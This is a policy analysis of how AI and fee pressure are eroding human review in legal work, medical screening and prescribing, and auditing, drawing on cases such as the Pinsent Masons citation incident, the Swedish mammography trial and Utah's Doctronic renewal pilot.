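Rule 5.1 of the American Bar Association's (ABA) model conduct rules covers the supervision of lawyers, as Rule 5.3 does for assistants. It requires a firm's partners to make reasonable efforts to have measures in place that keep its lawyers within the conduct rules, and anyone who directly supervises another lawyer to make reasonable efforts to see that the lawyer follows those rules. The ABA applied both 5.1 and 5.3 to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 (2024). According to a summary by the legal data company Vaquill,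 the opinion requires managing lawyers to set clear policies on AI, but how much to check depends on the tool and the task.

Court filings have a stricter rule. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing it. The lawyer therefore vouches for the inquiry as well as the arguments, though judges seldom have reason to ask about the inquiry unless the arguments are wrong.

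England's High Court went further in *Ayinde* (2025), a ruling on two cases in which lawyers had put false citations before the courts. It said lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources, such as the government's legislation database, whether they did the research themselves or are relying on someone else's. The court also told managing partners to take practical measures to ensure this happens, and said it would ask in future cases whether they had.

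### The count of invented citations

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It had 2,334 cases by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The quarterly count fell from 462 to 435 to 376 over the first three quarters of the year, and the fourth quarter had only 117 so far. That last figure will probably grow, since some cases are added after their quarter ends. The database gained about 150 cases between October 10 and late November, so at least 30 or so must belong to earlier quarters.

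Most of the people caught are not lawyers. Of the 1,492 American cases that Vaquill counted in October, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. But cases involving American lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and had already reached 361 in 2026. Britain has far fewer cases. Lee (2026) reports in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that a barrister's tracker reached 100 in October, including suspected cases.

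Penalties vary widely. Of the 587 American lawyer cases, Vaquill found a professional sanction recorded in 116 and a payment in 158. The median payment was $3,000, and the largest was $110,204, which may include legal fees as well as fines. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), a federal appeals court fined the lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practicing before it for six months. An English tribunal struck off a registered foreign lawyer who had used misleading AI-generated quotations to defend himself in a disciplinary case (Rose, 2026, *Lawyer struck off for using fake AI-generated cases before SDT*).

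Fines of this size are a weak reason to check citations. Suppose a brief cites 20 cases and a lawyer who charges $240 an hour needs three minutes to look up each one. The check costs $240, so if a $3,000 fine were the only risk, checking would save money only if the chance of being fined without it exceeded 8%. Suspension is a stronger reason to check, because a lawyer who bills 120 hours a month at that rate would lose about $173,000 in fees during six months away from all practice. Checking would then save money if the risk of suspension exceeded about 0.14%.

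### How the check failed at Pinsent Masons

Pinsent Masons, a large international law firm, had a policy requiring an appropriately qualified person to check all client work produced with AI. Judge Mullen's ruling in *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (2026) describes what happened instead, drawing partly on 59 pages of the firm's AI chats.

In March 2026 the firm asked the court to transfer an insolvency practitioner's cases to someone else. The judge asked what power he had to release the practitioner from liability in the liquidations. A junior associate put the question to an AI tool the firm was piloting, which produced a real rule number with made-up text granting that power. The answer included a warning to check the wording on the government's legislation website, but the associate apparently didn't.

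The associate emailed the text to a senior associate without mentioning AI. The senior associate had once looked for such a power and found none, but she assumed her colleague had found something she had missed. The partner, who had more than 25 years' experience, read the draft letter to the court, assumed the quotation was genuine and replied that it looked "good to go." The senior associate then gave the letter only a cursory review because the partner had already checked it.

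That afternoon the junior associate asked the tool about the rule again and got the same invented text, with more advice to verify it and a note that checking would take a few minutes. The associate removed the quotation marks and sent the letter nine minutes after the last exchange. Judge Mullen, surprised by a rule he didn't know, looked it up and found that the real one dealt with who may apply for a transfer.

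He asked for an explanation, and the associate used AI to draft that too. An early draft withdrew the claim and apologized without reservation. After several rounds of changes, the version that reached the court presented the invented text as a summary of several provisions. The senior associate approved that version, and the partner never saw it.

The judge made no final findings of fact, and the junior associate gave no statement. Legal Futures' *Junior solicitor used AI to draft misleading letters to court* reports that the judge considered referral to the regulator appropriate and contempt proceedings disproportionate. According to the Law Gazette, he also meant the ruling to serve as a "public admonishment" of the firm and its senior lawyers.

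The two senior lawyers had ten days and the authority to stop the letter, and they needed to look up only one rule. They didn't know that the text came from AI, but a junior lawyer can misquote a rule without AI, and checking it would have taken a few minutes either way.

A second reviewer adds much less protection when each relies on the other. If two reviewers each catch 60% of errors independently, only 16% get past both. If the second trusts the first instead of checking, 40% get through. In this case, neither reviewer had checked.

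Similarly, in April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, a New York firm with more than 900 lawyers, told a bankruptcy judge that an emergency motion contained fabricated citations and misquoted authorities (Law360, *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case*). According to Carrier Management, the firm's lawyers had not followed its AI policies, and a secondary review had missed the errors. Both firms could easily have afforded to check their citations.

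### Why invented citations are easy to catch

Anyone can look up a cited case to check whether it exists. The opposing lawyer gains from exposing a fake, and the judge may need to read the case anyway. Few other professional errors are seen within weeks by an expert who has a motive to find them.

*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) contrasts fake cases with arguments that subtly hurt the client. Misdescribing a real case falls between the two. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, a lawyer admitted using AI to revise a brief without verifying its citations, then filed a correction. According to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026), the correction removed the quotation marks from invented quotations but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. The opponents noticed only because they had read the cases.

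Specialized legal tools don't eliminate such errors. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found error rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that retrieve real documents before answering. Newer tools probably make fewer errors. AI can also invent facts. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that the state's highest court fined a lawyer after ChatGPT made up police testimony. Someone had to compare the brief with the trial record to discover that the testimony was invented.

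The problem is worse with contracts. No judge reads a lease when the parties sign it, and a landlord's lawyer who notices a mistake in the landlord's favor may have no reason to mention it. The tenant's lawyer could make the same error in a hundred leases before anyone litigates one.

An invented citation also works as an accidental test of the reviewer. Anyone who tried to open the case would have found nothing, so a fake in a filed brief is strong evidence that nobody checked that citation, and it casts doubt on the rest of the review. Better AI takes this test away by inventing fewer citations, so scandals can become rarer even if lawyers check no more than before. Suppose lawyers file 1,000 AI-drafted briefs and check the citations in only half of them. If 10% of the drafts contain a fake, about 50 unchecked briefs with fakes reach a court. If better tools reduce the rate to 1%, about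 five do.

### Fixed prices and AI-based firms

Hourly billing gives a firm some reason to review, because the client pays for the time. In the earlier price example, cutting review to a ten-minute glance would lose the firm $396 in revenue under hourly billing but add $396 to its profit under a fixed fee. A client who negotiates a fixed price to get some of the savings from AI may therefore weaken the review without intending to.

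Clients have good grounds for asking for lower fees. Under Opinion 512, a lawyer who bills by the hour may charge only for time spent, and it may be unreasonable to keep charging the same flat fee for work that AI has made much faster. Large clients can demand a discount, as KPMG did from its own auditor, but it is unclear how far law firms have cut their prices. *Future of law* (Thomas, 2026) quotes Pranav Srivastava, a partner at an Indian law firm, who expects AI to put pressure on hourly billing and some clients to stop using lawyers for predictable tasks.

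New firms are already competing on price. Conclusive Legal, which describes itself as "human first," launched in England in November 2026 with fixed-price litigation and fixed-fee document reviews (Legal Futures, *AI-native litigation firm goes live after SRA approval*, 2026). Another AI-based firm gained more than 150 clients in six months (Rose, *AI-native startup looking to "redesign how a law firm works"*, 2026). These launches are evidence of demand, but client numbers don't show how long a lawyer spends on each document.

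### Garfield's review conditions

Garfield AI, which English regulators authorized in 2025, helps businesses recover debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court. It charges £2 for a polite reminder and £7.50 for a formal letter before a claim. If a lawyer's time costs £100 an hour, those fees pay for 72 seconds and four and a half minutes of review, respectively. Garfield also earns fixed costs once a claim begins, which could help pay for a fuller review.

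The SRA authorized the firm on several conditions. The system can't propose case law, so it shouldn't invent citations, the best-known kind of legal AI error. It needs the client's approval before taking each step. The firm has to monitor quality, with closer oversight during the launch, and named solicitors remain responsible for everything the system produces.

The client's approval can catch some errors. A plumber knows whether a customer owes £900, but probably doesn't know whether the legal deadline for suing has passed. A solicitor still has to catch legal errors. Philip Young, the firm's founder, checked every output himself at first, but the Law Gazette pointed out that this would not be viable if the system took off. Young planned to move to "risk-based sampling" once he was confident in the results, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*.

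Young told Thomas that, as of April 2026, a lawyer still checked the documents drafted by the language model but comparatively rarely changed anything. He said the human reviewer might soon be "more a risk factor than a benefit." The low rate of changes is weak evidence for that conclusion, because a lawyer who rarely changes the drafts also rarely makes them worse. Few changes could mean that the drafts are good or that the lawyer has stopped reading closely. Garfield could find out which by planting errors in drafts and seeing whether the lawyer catches them.

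The case for sampling is better because debt letters are short and similar, so a sample is informative. By the statistical rule used earlier, finding no mistakes in 300 letters would show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% contain one. At five minutes a letter, that takes 25 hours, which is manageable for a firm sending tens of thousands of letters. Debtors also have good reason to dispute a wrong claim, and the possible loss is limited. Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm* reports that in 2026 a client won her full £7,000 with Garfield's help after a three-hour hearing. One win is weak evidence of accuracy, but a hearing does test the work in front of an opponent.

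### Legal services without a lawyer on each case

LawFairy, which the SRA authorized in February 2026, goes further than Garfield. It handles immigration questions with encoded rules and flags for human input the cases that need judgment, such as those that depend on whether an applicant is credible. This is exception review, so no lawyer has to examine the cases that the rules can settle. LawFairy completed its first consumer case, a UK visa for a Swiss national, in November, according to *First satisfied client for groundbreaking technology-only law firm* (Rose, 2026).

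Encoded rules give the same answer every time, which makes them easier to test than a language model. Sönke Lund, a lawyer interviewed by Thomas, worries that such a system could miss an exception its rules don't capture. It would then not flag the cases that most need a lawyer. LawFairy could check for missed exceptions by having a person read a random sample of unflagged cases.

American states mostly reserve legal advice for licensed lawyers. In 2020, Utah's Supreme Court opened a regulatory "sandbox" in which companies can get permission to provide legal services through software or nonlawyers. The companies report data on complaints and harm, including wrong legal results, lost rights and unnecessary purchases. Openly permitting such services and monitoring the results is better than ignoring review that exists in name only, but complaint data leave out errors that clients never notice.

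Since 2021, Arizona has licensed law firms with owners who aren't lawyers, as long as a lawyer is responsible for compliance. In 2025 it licensed one owned by KPMG. Licensed lawyers still provide the legal services. Nonlawyer owners can pay for better software and testing, but they can also press for faster work, and they have no law license that a disciplinary board could suspend.

Governments are pursuing both looser and tighter rules for AI legal services. Thomas reported in April 2026 that no other jurisdiction had followed England in authorizing AI-based firms, though some Canadian provinces let companies test new legal services under supervision. New York legislators have considered a bill that would make chatbot owners liable for advice that only licensed professionals may give. Such a law would restrict services like LawFairy's far more than it would a partner who signs AI drafts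 without reading them, because the partner has a license.

### Whether sanctions are restoring the check

Invented citations fell while more lawyers were using AI. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates used it at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. If use is rising while the number of invented citations falls, the rate per AI-assisted filing has probably dropped even faster. Suspensions and public embarrassment may well have taught lawyers to look up their citations.

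Regulators have also started to ask how the work was done. According to Slaughter and May, an English immigration tribunal warned in *Munir* (2026) that lawyers who fail to supervise the use of AI are likely to be referred to the SRA. Legal Futures' *SRA supervision and AI* (2026) predicts that firms will have to show they were in control of their systems. If inspectors asked for this proof without waiting for a scandal, they could catch errors that no judge would notice.

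But Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better AI, and the sanctions still depend heavily on someone finding a false citation. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes a study in which service workers didn't check AI output, mainly because the errors were getting no attention. Judges now examine citations closely, but they can't do the same for a missing argument or a contract they never see.

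Sanctions have probably made lawyers check citations more but done much less to improve the rest of their review. Firms can satisfy judges by using software to confirm that the cases in each brief exist, without a lawyer reading any more of it. Courts could test this better by picking filings at random and checking whether the cited cases support the arguments. If unsupported citations declined along with invented ones, it would be much easier to believe that sanctions have improved review more broadly.

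### Which legal work will lose full review first

Full review is most vulnerable in standardized work at a low fixed price, especially if errors take years to surface.

| Work | Who might notice an error | Likely first change |
|---|---|---|
| Court briefs | Judge or opponent, often within weeks | Software checks citations, and lawyers read the arguments less closely |
| Small debt letters | Debtor, often within weeks | Lawyers openly move to sampled review |
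| Rule-based visa applications | Immigration officials, when they decide | Lawyers see only flagged cases |
| Routine leases and contracts | Often nobody until a dispute, perhaps years later | Lawyers keep approving drafts but stop examining them |

Debt letters and visa applications will probably be the first work to lose full review openly, because firms like Garfield and LawFairy have a regulator's approval and a business model that depends on using little of a lawyer's time. Errors in this work are also easier to find because feedback comes quickly. Routine leases and contracts for small clients are more likely to lose full review quietly. If a firm sells 1,000 lease reviews at a fixed price and cuts each from 30 minutes to three, it saves 450 hours, or $108,000 at $240 an hour. Its clients get the same letter approving the lease, and most will never have a dispute that would reveal a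 mistake.

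## Medicine: second readers, autonomous devices and prescribing

A later diagnosis often shows whether a medical check missed an illness, while a mistake in a lease may never come to light. Hospitals can therefore drop a check in a trial and count the illnesses they miss. Breast screening has the best evidence of this kind. Many European programs have two radiologists read every mammogram. This is expensive, and a shortage of breast radiologists makes it hard to sustain in several countries, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*.

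### The Swedish mammography trial

Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to breast cancer screening with or without AI. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, AI software first scored each exam for cancer risk. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist then read the exams with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. The software also helped the radiologists look for suspicious areas.

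About 90% of the exams in the AI group went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. At that rate, 1,000 exams need 1,100 readings instead of 2,000, or 45% fewer. The interim results showed a 44.3% reduction.

The full results are in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the extra detections didn't come with more false alarms.

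The main question was whether more women would develop interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next round. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, which is 12% lower but not a statistically significant difference. The margin of error ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher, so the AI arrangement narrowly passed.

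The rise in sensitivity probably overstates the benefit to patients. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening. Interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the 1.4 extra cancers would not otherwise have appeared within two years. Finding them early may save lives later, but some might never have caused harm. Encouragingly, sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which are more often harmless.

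The trial is still very good evidence that most of these women didn't need a second radiologist. It doesn't show that one radiologist without AI would do as well. A radiologist examined every mammogram, so the trial reduced human review without ending it.

### Which programs have dropped a reader

The screening program in the Copenhagen region began sending lower-risk exams to one radiologist in late 2021, before the Swedish results were available. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection in Denmark rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 exams after the change, false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, and radiologists had 33.5% less reading to do. Because the comparison is between two periods, other changes may explain part of the improvement.

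In 2023, Capio Sankt Göran hospital in Stockholm began using AI in place of one of the two radiologists who read each mammogram. The hospital had taken part in the ScreenTrustCAD trial, in which one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists. AI alone found 2% fewer, which was within the margin the trial allowed. Two radiologists also read every mammogram in the trial, so no woman depended on the AI alone. Radiologists discussed each exam that the AI flagged before recalling anyone.

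Germany still has two radiologists read each mammogram. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covered 463,094 women, and radiologists who used AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 for those who didn't. The radiologists could choose when to use AI, so the two groups of exams may have differed in other ways. In 2025, the government in England announced a trial with nearly 700,000 women, partly to find out whether one reader with AI is enough.

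### Computer-aided detection in the United States

American radiologists had already used an earlier generation of software for mammograms. The FDA approved the first computer-aided detection system in 1998. It marked suspicious spots on the image for the radiologist to look at again, and nearly all of the spots were harmless. Medicare began paying extra for computer-aided detection in the early 2000s, and by 2008 radiologists used it on about three-quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

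*Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton et al., 2007), published after the payments began, found that specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% at clinics that adopted the software, which means 30 more false alarms for every 1,000 women without cancer. The clinics also did about 20% more biopsies, without a clear gain in cancers found.

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman and colleagues, 2015) examined more than 600,000 mammograms. Sensitivity was 85.3% with computer-aided detection software and 87.3% without it. Radiologists who read mammograms both with and without the software missed more cancers when they used it, perhaps because they relied on its marks. Lehman and colleagues estimated that the software cost more than $400 million a year. Medicare later included its extra payment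 for the software in the ordinary fee for a mammogram.

In the United States one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, so the software had no second reader to replace. It added to the bill and left the radiologist's job unchanged. Clinics were paid to run the software whether or not it found any cancers. European programs had more reason to measure accuracy, because they planned to remove a reader and would be blamed for any cancers they missed.

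### An eye exam without an eye doctor

In 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, which detects retinal damage caused by diabetes, a condition that can eventually lead to blindness. It was the first device to give a diagnosis without a doctor interpreting the image. A trained staff member at an ordinary clinic photographs the patient's eyes, and the software recommends either a visit to an eye specialist or another test in 12 months. It may be used only for adults with diabetes who haven't already been diagnosed with retinal disease.

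The maker tested the device at ten primary care sites. Among 819 patients whose results could be analyzed, it identified 173 of the 198 who had more than mild disease and correctly cleared 556 of the other 621. An eye specialist sees everyone the device refers, so a person checks its false alarms. Nobody checks the patients it wrongly clears, as it did 25 in the trial, until their next exam, but this disease usually progresses slowly enough for annual testing to catch many of them.

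For many patients, the alternative to an AI test is no exam at all. In a 2024 trial by Wolf and colleagues, every young person with diabetes who was offered the AI test on the spot completed it, while only 22% of those referred to an eye specialist had an exam within six months. When so few patients follow up on a referral, a test that misses one case in eight can still find far more disease than referral does.

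The maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, carries malpractice insurance and accepts liability for wrong results when clinics use the device as intended. The American Medical Association has argued since 2019 that developers of autonomous AI should do this. The clinic remains responsible for testing the right patients and following up on referrals. Because Digital Diagnostics loses money when its product is wrong, it has more reason than legal AI vendors to improve its product.

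### Normal chest X-rays and harmless skin lesions

ChestLink, software from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European approval in 2022 to report chest X-rays on its own when it classifies them as normal with high confidence. Radiologists report the rest. The company first runs the software on a hospital's old images, then has people supervise its reports, and then lets it work alone.

*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023) tested AI software on X-rays from 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals. The software held back 99.1% of the abnormal images for a radiologist, while the original radiology reports had described only 72.3% of them as abnormal. To miss so few, it also held back most of the normal images, and could clear only 28% of them, or 7.8% of the total. At that rate, a hospital that reports 100,000 chest X-rays a year would still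 need radiologists for about 92,000 of them.

How much work the software saves depends on the threshold someone sets for clearing an image. In a second study, *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024), Plesner and colleagues found that a different system could clear 24.5% of unremarkable images if it caught 99.9% of abnormal ones, and 52.7% if it caught 98%. The looser setting saves more than twice as much work but misses 20 times as many abnormal images. The AI's misses were also more serious on average than the radiologists'. A hospital under financial pressure could loosen the setting without visibly changing who signs which reports, so a regulator that permits this kind of software should also set the threshold.

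In England, software called DERM assesses photographs of skin lesions from patients whose family doctors suspect cancer. If it classifies a lesion as benign, the hospital can discharge the patient without a dermatologist looking at the image. In 2025 DERM received European approval for this use, and NICE, which advises the National Health Service (NHS) on treatments, allowed hospitals to use it for three years while they collect more evidence. NICE thought DERM could roughly halve the number of urgent cases dermatologists see, and asked for more evidence about patients with black or brown skin.

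Monitoring DERM is harder than monitoring the eye test, because a discharged patient has no next appointment at which a doctor might spot a missed melanoma. Before the three years are up, hospitals could check discharged patients against cancer registries or have a dermatologist examine a random sample of the lesions DERM classified as benign.

### Utah's prescription pilot

Since January 2026, an AI system from the company Doctronic has renewed prescriptions in Utah. The state's AI office can suspend particular rules for a company that agrees to supervision. Doctronic may renew about 190 drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The patient photographs the old label or bottle. The system looks up the prescription in a national pharmacy database, then asks about side effects, other medicines and recent illness. It refers doubtful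 cases to a physician.

Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) set out three phases of review.

| Phase | Renewals covered | What physicians check |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, after the AI has issued it |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

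The AI becomes autonomous in phase two, because a physician who finds a mistake can phone the patient but can't stop the prescription from being issued.

The state later tightened the first step. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now needs 250 prescriptions and the office's approval before it can move to phase two. This is an improvement because, under the old rule, blood thinners could have advanced even if most of the first 250 patients were renewing cholesterol pills.

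Even so, 250 renewals is a small sample for a dangerous drug. If none were harmful, the statistical rule used for law firms' drafts would show only that the share of harmful renewals is probably below 1.2%. Sampling in phase three would also be slow to reveal rare mistakes. If the system issued 10,000 renewals a month and ten were dangerous, a 5% sample would have about a 60% chance of missing all ten. But sampling would save a lot of time. At four minutes per renewal, physicians would need about 667 hours a month to check every renewal and 33 hours to check the sample.

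### The pilot's results so far

In May, the state published results for the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one physician approved the renewal in 97% of cases.

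The 97% figure is less impressive than it looks. The second physician saw only the cases in which the first had doubts, so a second opinion could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. Both physicians also relied on the information the AI had gathered, so they may not have noticed if it failed to ask about something. The physicians worked for Doctronic, and the state has since started an independent review.

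Utah has set a higher standard for a second company, Legion Health, which renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs. Physicians have to agree with more than 98% of its first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to a page from the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's original agreement listed how often physicians agreed as a benchmark but didn't set a minimum, and Doctronic's early results wouldn't have met Legion's.

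When the AI sent a case to a physician, the physician thought the AI had been too cautious 31% of the time. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company can "tune the system" to approve more. The state seems less eager, since it called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system in its data sheet, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations*. If Doctronic loosens the system, physicians should start checking every case again, because the earlier results came from a more cautious version.

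About three months into the pilot, the state had no reports of serious safety incidents. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that no disagreement between physicians and the AI was rated worse than "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers found weaknesses that a user could deliberately exploit, though the office thought typical patients were unlikely to be harmed. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. As of July 2026, physicians were still checking every renewal, so there were no results from autonomous use.

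### The dispute with Utah's doctors

The state's medical licensing board learned about the pilot from the news. In April, 11 of its 14 members called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Board (2026) argued that each refill requires a clinical decision and that patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), the board's chair, Alan Smith, gave the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. He said he often finds that a patient's condition has changed after six months.

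The state replied that a physician was approving every prescription in the first phase, which addressed the immediate concern but not the one about later phases. The state has since formed a working group with the board and removed two drugs, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. In May it considered whether the pilot should require access to patients' health records (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026)). Access would help a reviewer notice a condition the patient forgot to mention.

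Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks Utah should have asked for data on refills before the launch. Doctronic's main study had compared the system's diagnoses with those of doctors in 500 urgent-care consultations, but it didn't test whether the system could tell when a long-standing prescription had become unsafe. Bressman's criticism is fair, although checking every early case was a reasonable way to collect that data, provided the state doesn't end those checks before it has enough.

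### Whose name is on the prescription

Every AI renewal carries the name of a licensed physician, even in the later phases, when the physician may never have seen the case. The state says in its published answers that the licensing standards for these physicians are "untouched." But in the agreement, the licensing division promises not to take action against a Doctronic physician who relies on the AI "solely by being the named prescriber" and doesn't deal directly with the patient.

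Utah has in effect let physicians sign off on cases they haven't examined and told them they won't lose their licenses for it. This is fairer than making them answer for cases they never saw, but it also removes one of their main reasons to insist on seeing them. The state could get the same result more honestly by naming the company as the prescriber.

Patients keep their right to sue, and companies in the program must either carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves. Doctronic says it has such a policy. Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't yet decided whether the company would be responsible in the way a prescribing doctor is.

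In October, Utah went further and approved a pilot in which Nolla Health's AI writes first prescriptions for acne, with prices from $4.99 a month and three stages of physician review (Bruce (2026), *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). If a physician's time costs $150 an hour, the lowest monthly fee pays for about two minutes. Nolla can probably afford to have a physician check every case during a small trial, but not for long at that price. Acne creams are still a sensible place to start, because mistakes are usually mild and patients can see whether the treatment works. Two large Utah health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also joined the experiment (Bruce (2026), *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

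### Federal policy and new bills

How federal law regulates medical software depends partly on whether a doctor can check the software's output. Since 2016, software that gives recommendations to health professionals has been exempt from FDA device rules if it meets several conditions, including that the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation. Software that analyzes medical images or advises patients directly doesn't qualify.

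In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on this exemption. It had previously treated software as a device if it gave a single recommendation rather than a list of options. It now generally doesn't intend to enforce device rules against such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the exemption's other conditions are met. The exemption requires that doctors be able to review the software's reasoning, but it doesn't require anyone to check whether they do. A vendor can therefore qualify by displaying a good explanation, even if doctors have no time to read it.

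Doctronic deals directly with patients, so this exemption doesn't seem to apply. An article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, quoted by the consumer group Public Citizen, concluded that Doctronic's chatbot "should probably be considered a device." The company's executives consider it part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. As of July, the FDA had not authorized any AI chatbot and had shown little interest in stopping this one.

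A bill in Congress would let AI prescribe drugs with a state's approval, but it hasn't left committee, according to Penn LDI, a health policy institute. Legislators in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services, and many such bills follow a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favors AI. Texas and Wyoming, like Utah, can waive rules for AI companies. By contrast, an Oregon law that took effect in January bars nonhuman entities from using nursing titles (Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*). Such a law restricts titles, so by itself it wouldn't stop a hospital from giving AI a nurse's work.

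### Payment, shortages and radiologists' workload

Public screening programs in Europe have fixed budgets and too few radiologists, so they gain from every reading they can safely drop. American hospitals have mixed incentives. Medicare's fee for interpreting a scan pays for a physician's work, so a hospital that let AI report a scan alone would usually lose it. The eye test is an exception because it has had its own billing code since 2021. Even so, *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Wu et al., 2023) found only about 15,000 claims for such tests by the middle of 2023.

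Paying radiologists per scan does more to keep them signing reports than to keep them reading scans carefully. A radiologist who earns $40 a scan and spends six minutes on each makes $400 an hour. One who trusts the AI and spends three minutes makes $800. The US doesn't limit how many scans a radiologist can read in a day, as it does for Pap smears. Federal mammography rules require radiologists to read at least 960 exams over two years to keep their skills up, but they set no maximum.

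AI hasn't put radiologists out of work, and they were in short supply at the start of 2026. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training them. In 2025 American programs offered a record 1,208 training positions in radiology, and average pay was about $520,000, 48% more than in 2015, according to Deena Mousa's *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists* (2025). British radiologists' professional body estimated that the country had about 30% fewer radiologists than it needed.

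A shortage of radiologists gives them more power to refuse unsafe workloads, since they can easily find another job. It also leaves hospitals with a backlog of unread scans, and a careful radiologist can't help a patient whose scan goes unread for six weeks. Where the backlog is long, letting AI clear the safest cases may improve care even if it makes a few mistakes a radiologist would catch.

### Checks that ended on evidence and checks that ended on cost

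Cost was a reason for nearly all of these changes, but they differ in how much the hospital or regulator knew before removing the check.

| Check | Evidence before the change | Who might notice a missed problem |
|---|---|---|
| Second reading of lower-risk mammograms | A large randomized trial, though Copenhagen moved before its results | The patient, or radiologists at the next screening |
| Specialist's reading of diabetic eye photographs | A trial at ten primary care sites | Staff at the next annual test |
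| Radiologist's report on normal chest X-rays | Comparisons with radiologists on past images | Often nobody until the patient gets worse |
| Dermatologist's look at benign skin lesions | NHS experience, with more data still to come | The patient, if the lesion changes |
| Physician's approval of prescription renewals | A small review by the company's own physicians, with approval still required as of July | A pharmacist or the patient |

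The case that evidence justified removing a human check is strongest for mammography and the eye test. It is weaker for chest X-rays and skin lesions, where the software seems accurate but hospitals have less chance of learning about its mistakes. If Utah ends individual approval of prescriptions on the basis of the results it had published by May, it will have given cost and convenience more weight than evidence.

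None of these cases clearly shows a hospital openly dropping a check only to save money. Regulators require some evidence before they let software work alone, which seems to prevent the worst decisions, but they require much less when a doctor remains nominally in charge. Cost pressure is therefore more likely to weaken the reviews that medicine still requires, such as a radiologist's reading of a scan that AI has already marked as normal, because a hospital can shorten them without running a trial or asking permission.

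## Accounting: fee competition before and after AI

American auditors have competed openly on price since the late 1970s, so there are almost fifty years of evidence on how lower fees affect a required check. Managers who choose a cheap, superficial audit save their company money, while investors and lenders bear much of the risk. AI now gives managers a new reason to ask for a discount.

### The end of the ban on bidding

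For most of the twentieth century, American accountants' ethics rules restricted competition between them. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the national professional body, barred its members from bidding against each other on price, soliciting clients and advertising. In the late 1970s the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission threatened antitrust action, and the AICPA dropped the bans.

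*The Relative Importance of Auditing to the Accounting Profession* (Walker and Doll, 1988) describes the price war that followed among the eight largest firms. Some firms bid less than half their standard rates to win a client. Others offered free work or fixed their fees for three to five years. Many executives thought one large firm's approval was as good as another's, so they chose the cheapest. The number of public companies that changed auditors rose from 194 in 1978 to 719 in 1987. Fees were the reason companies gave most often in 1987.

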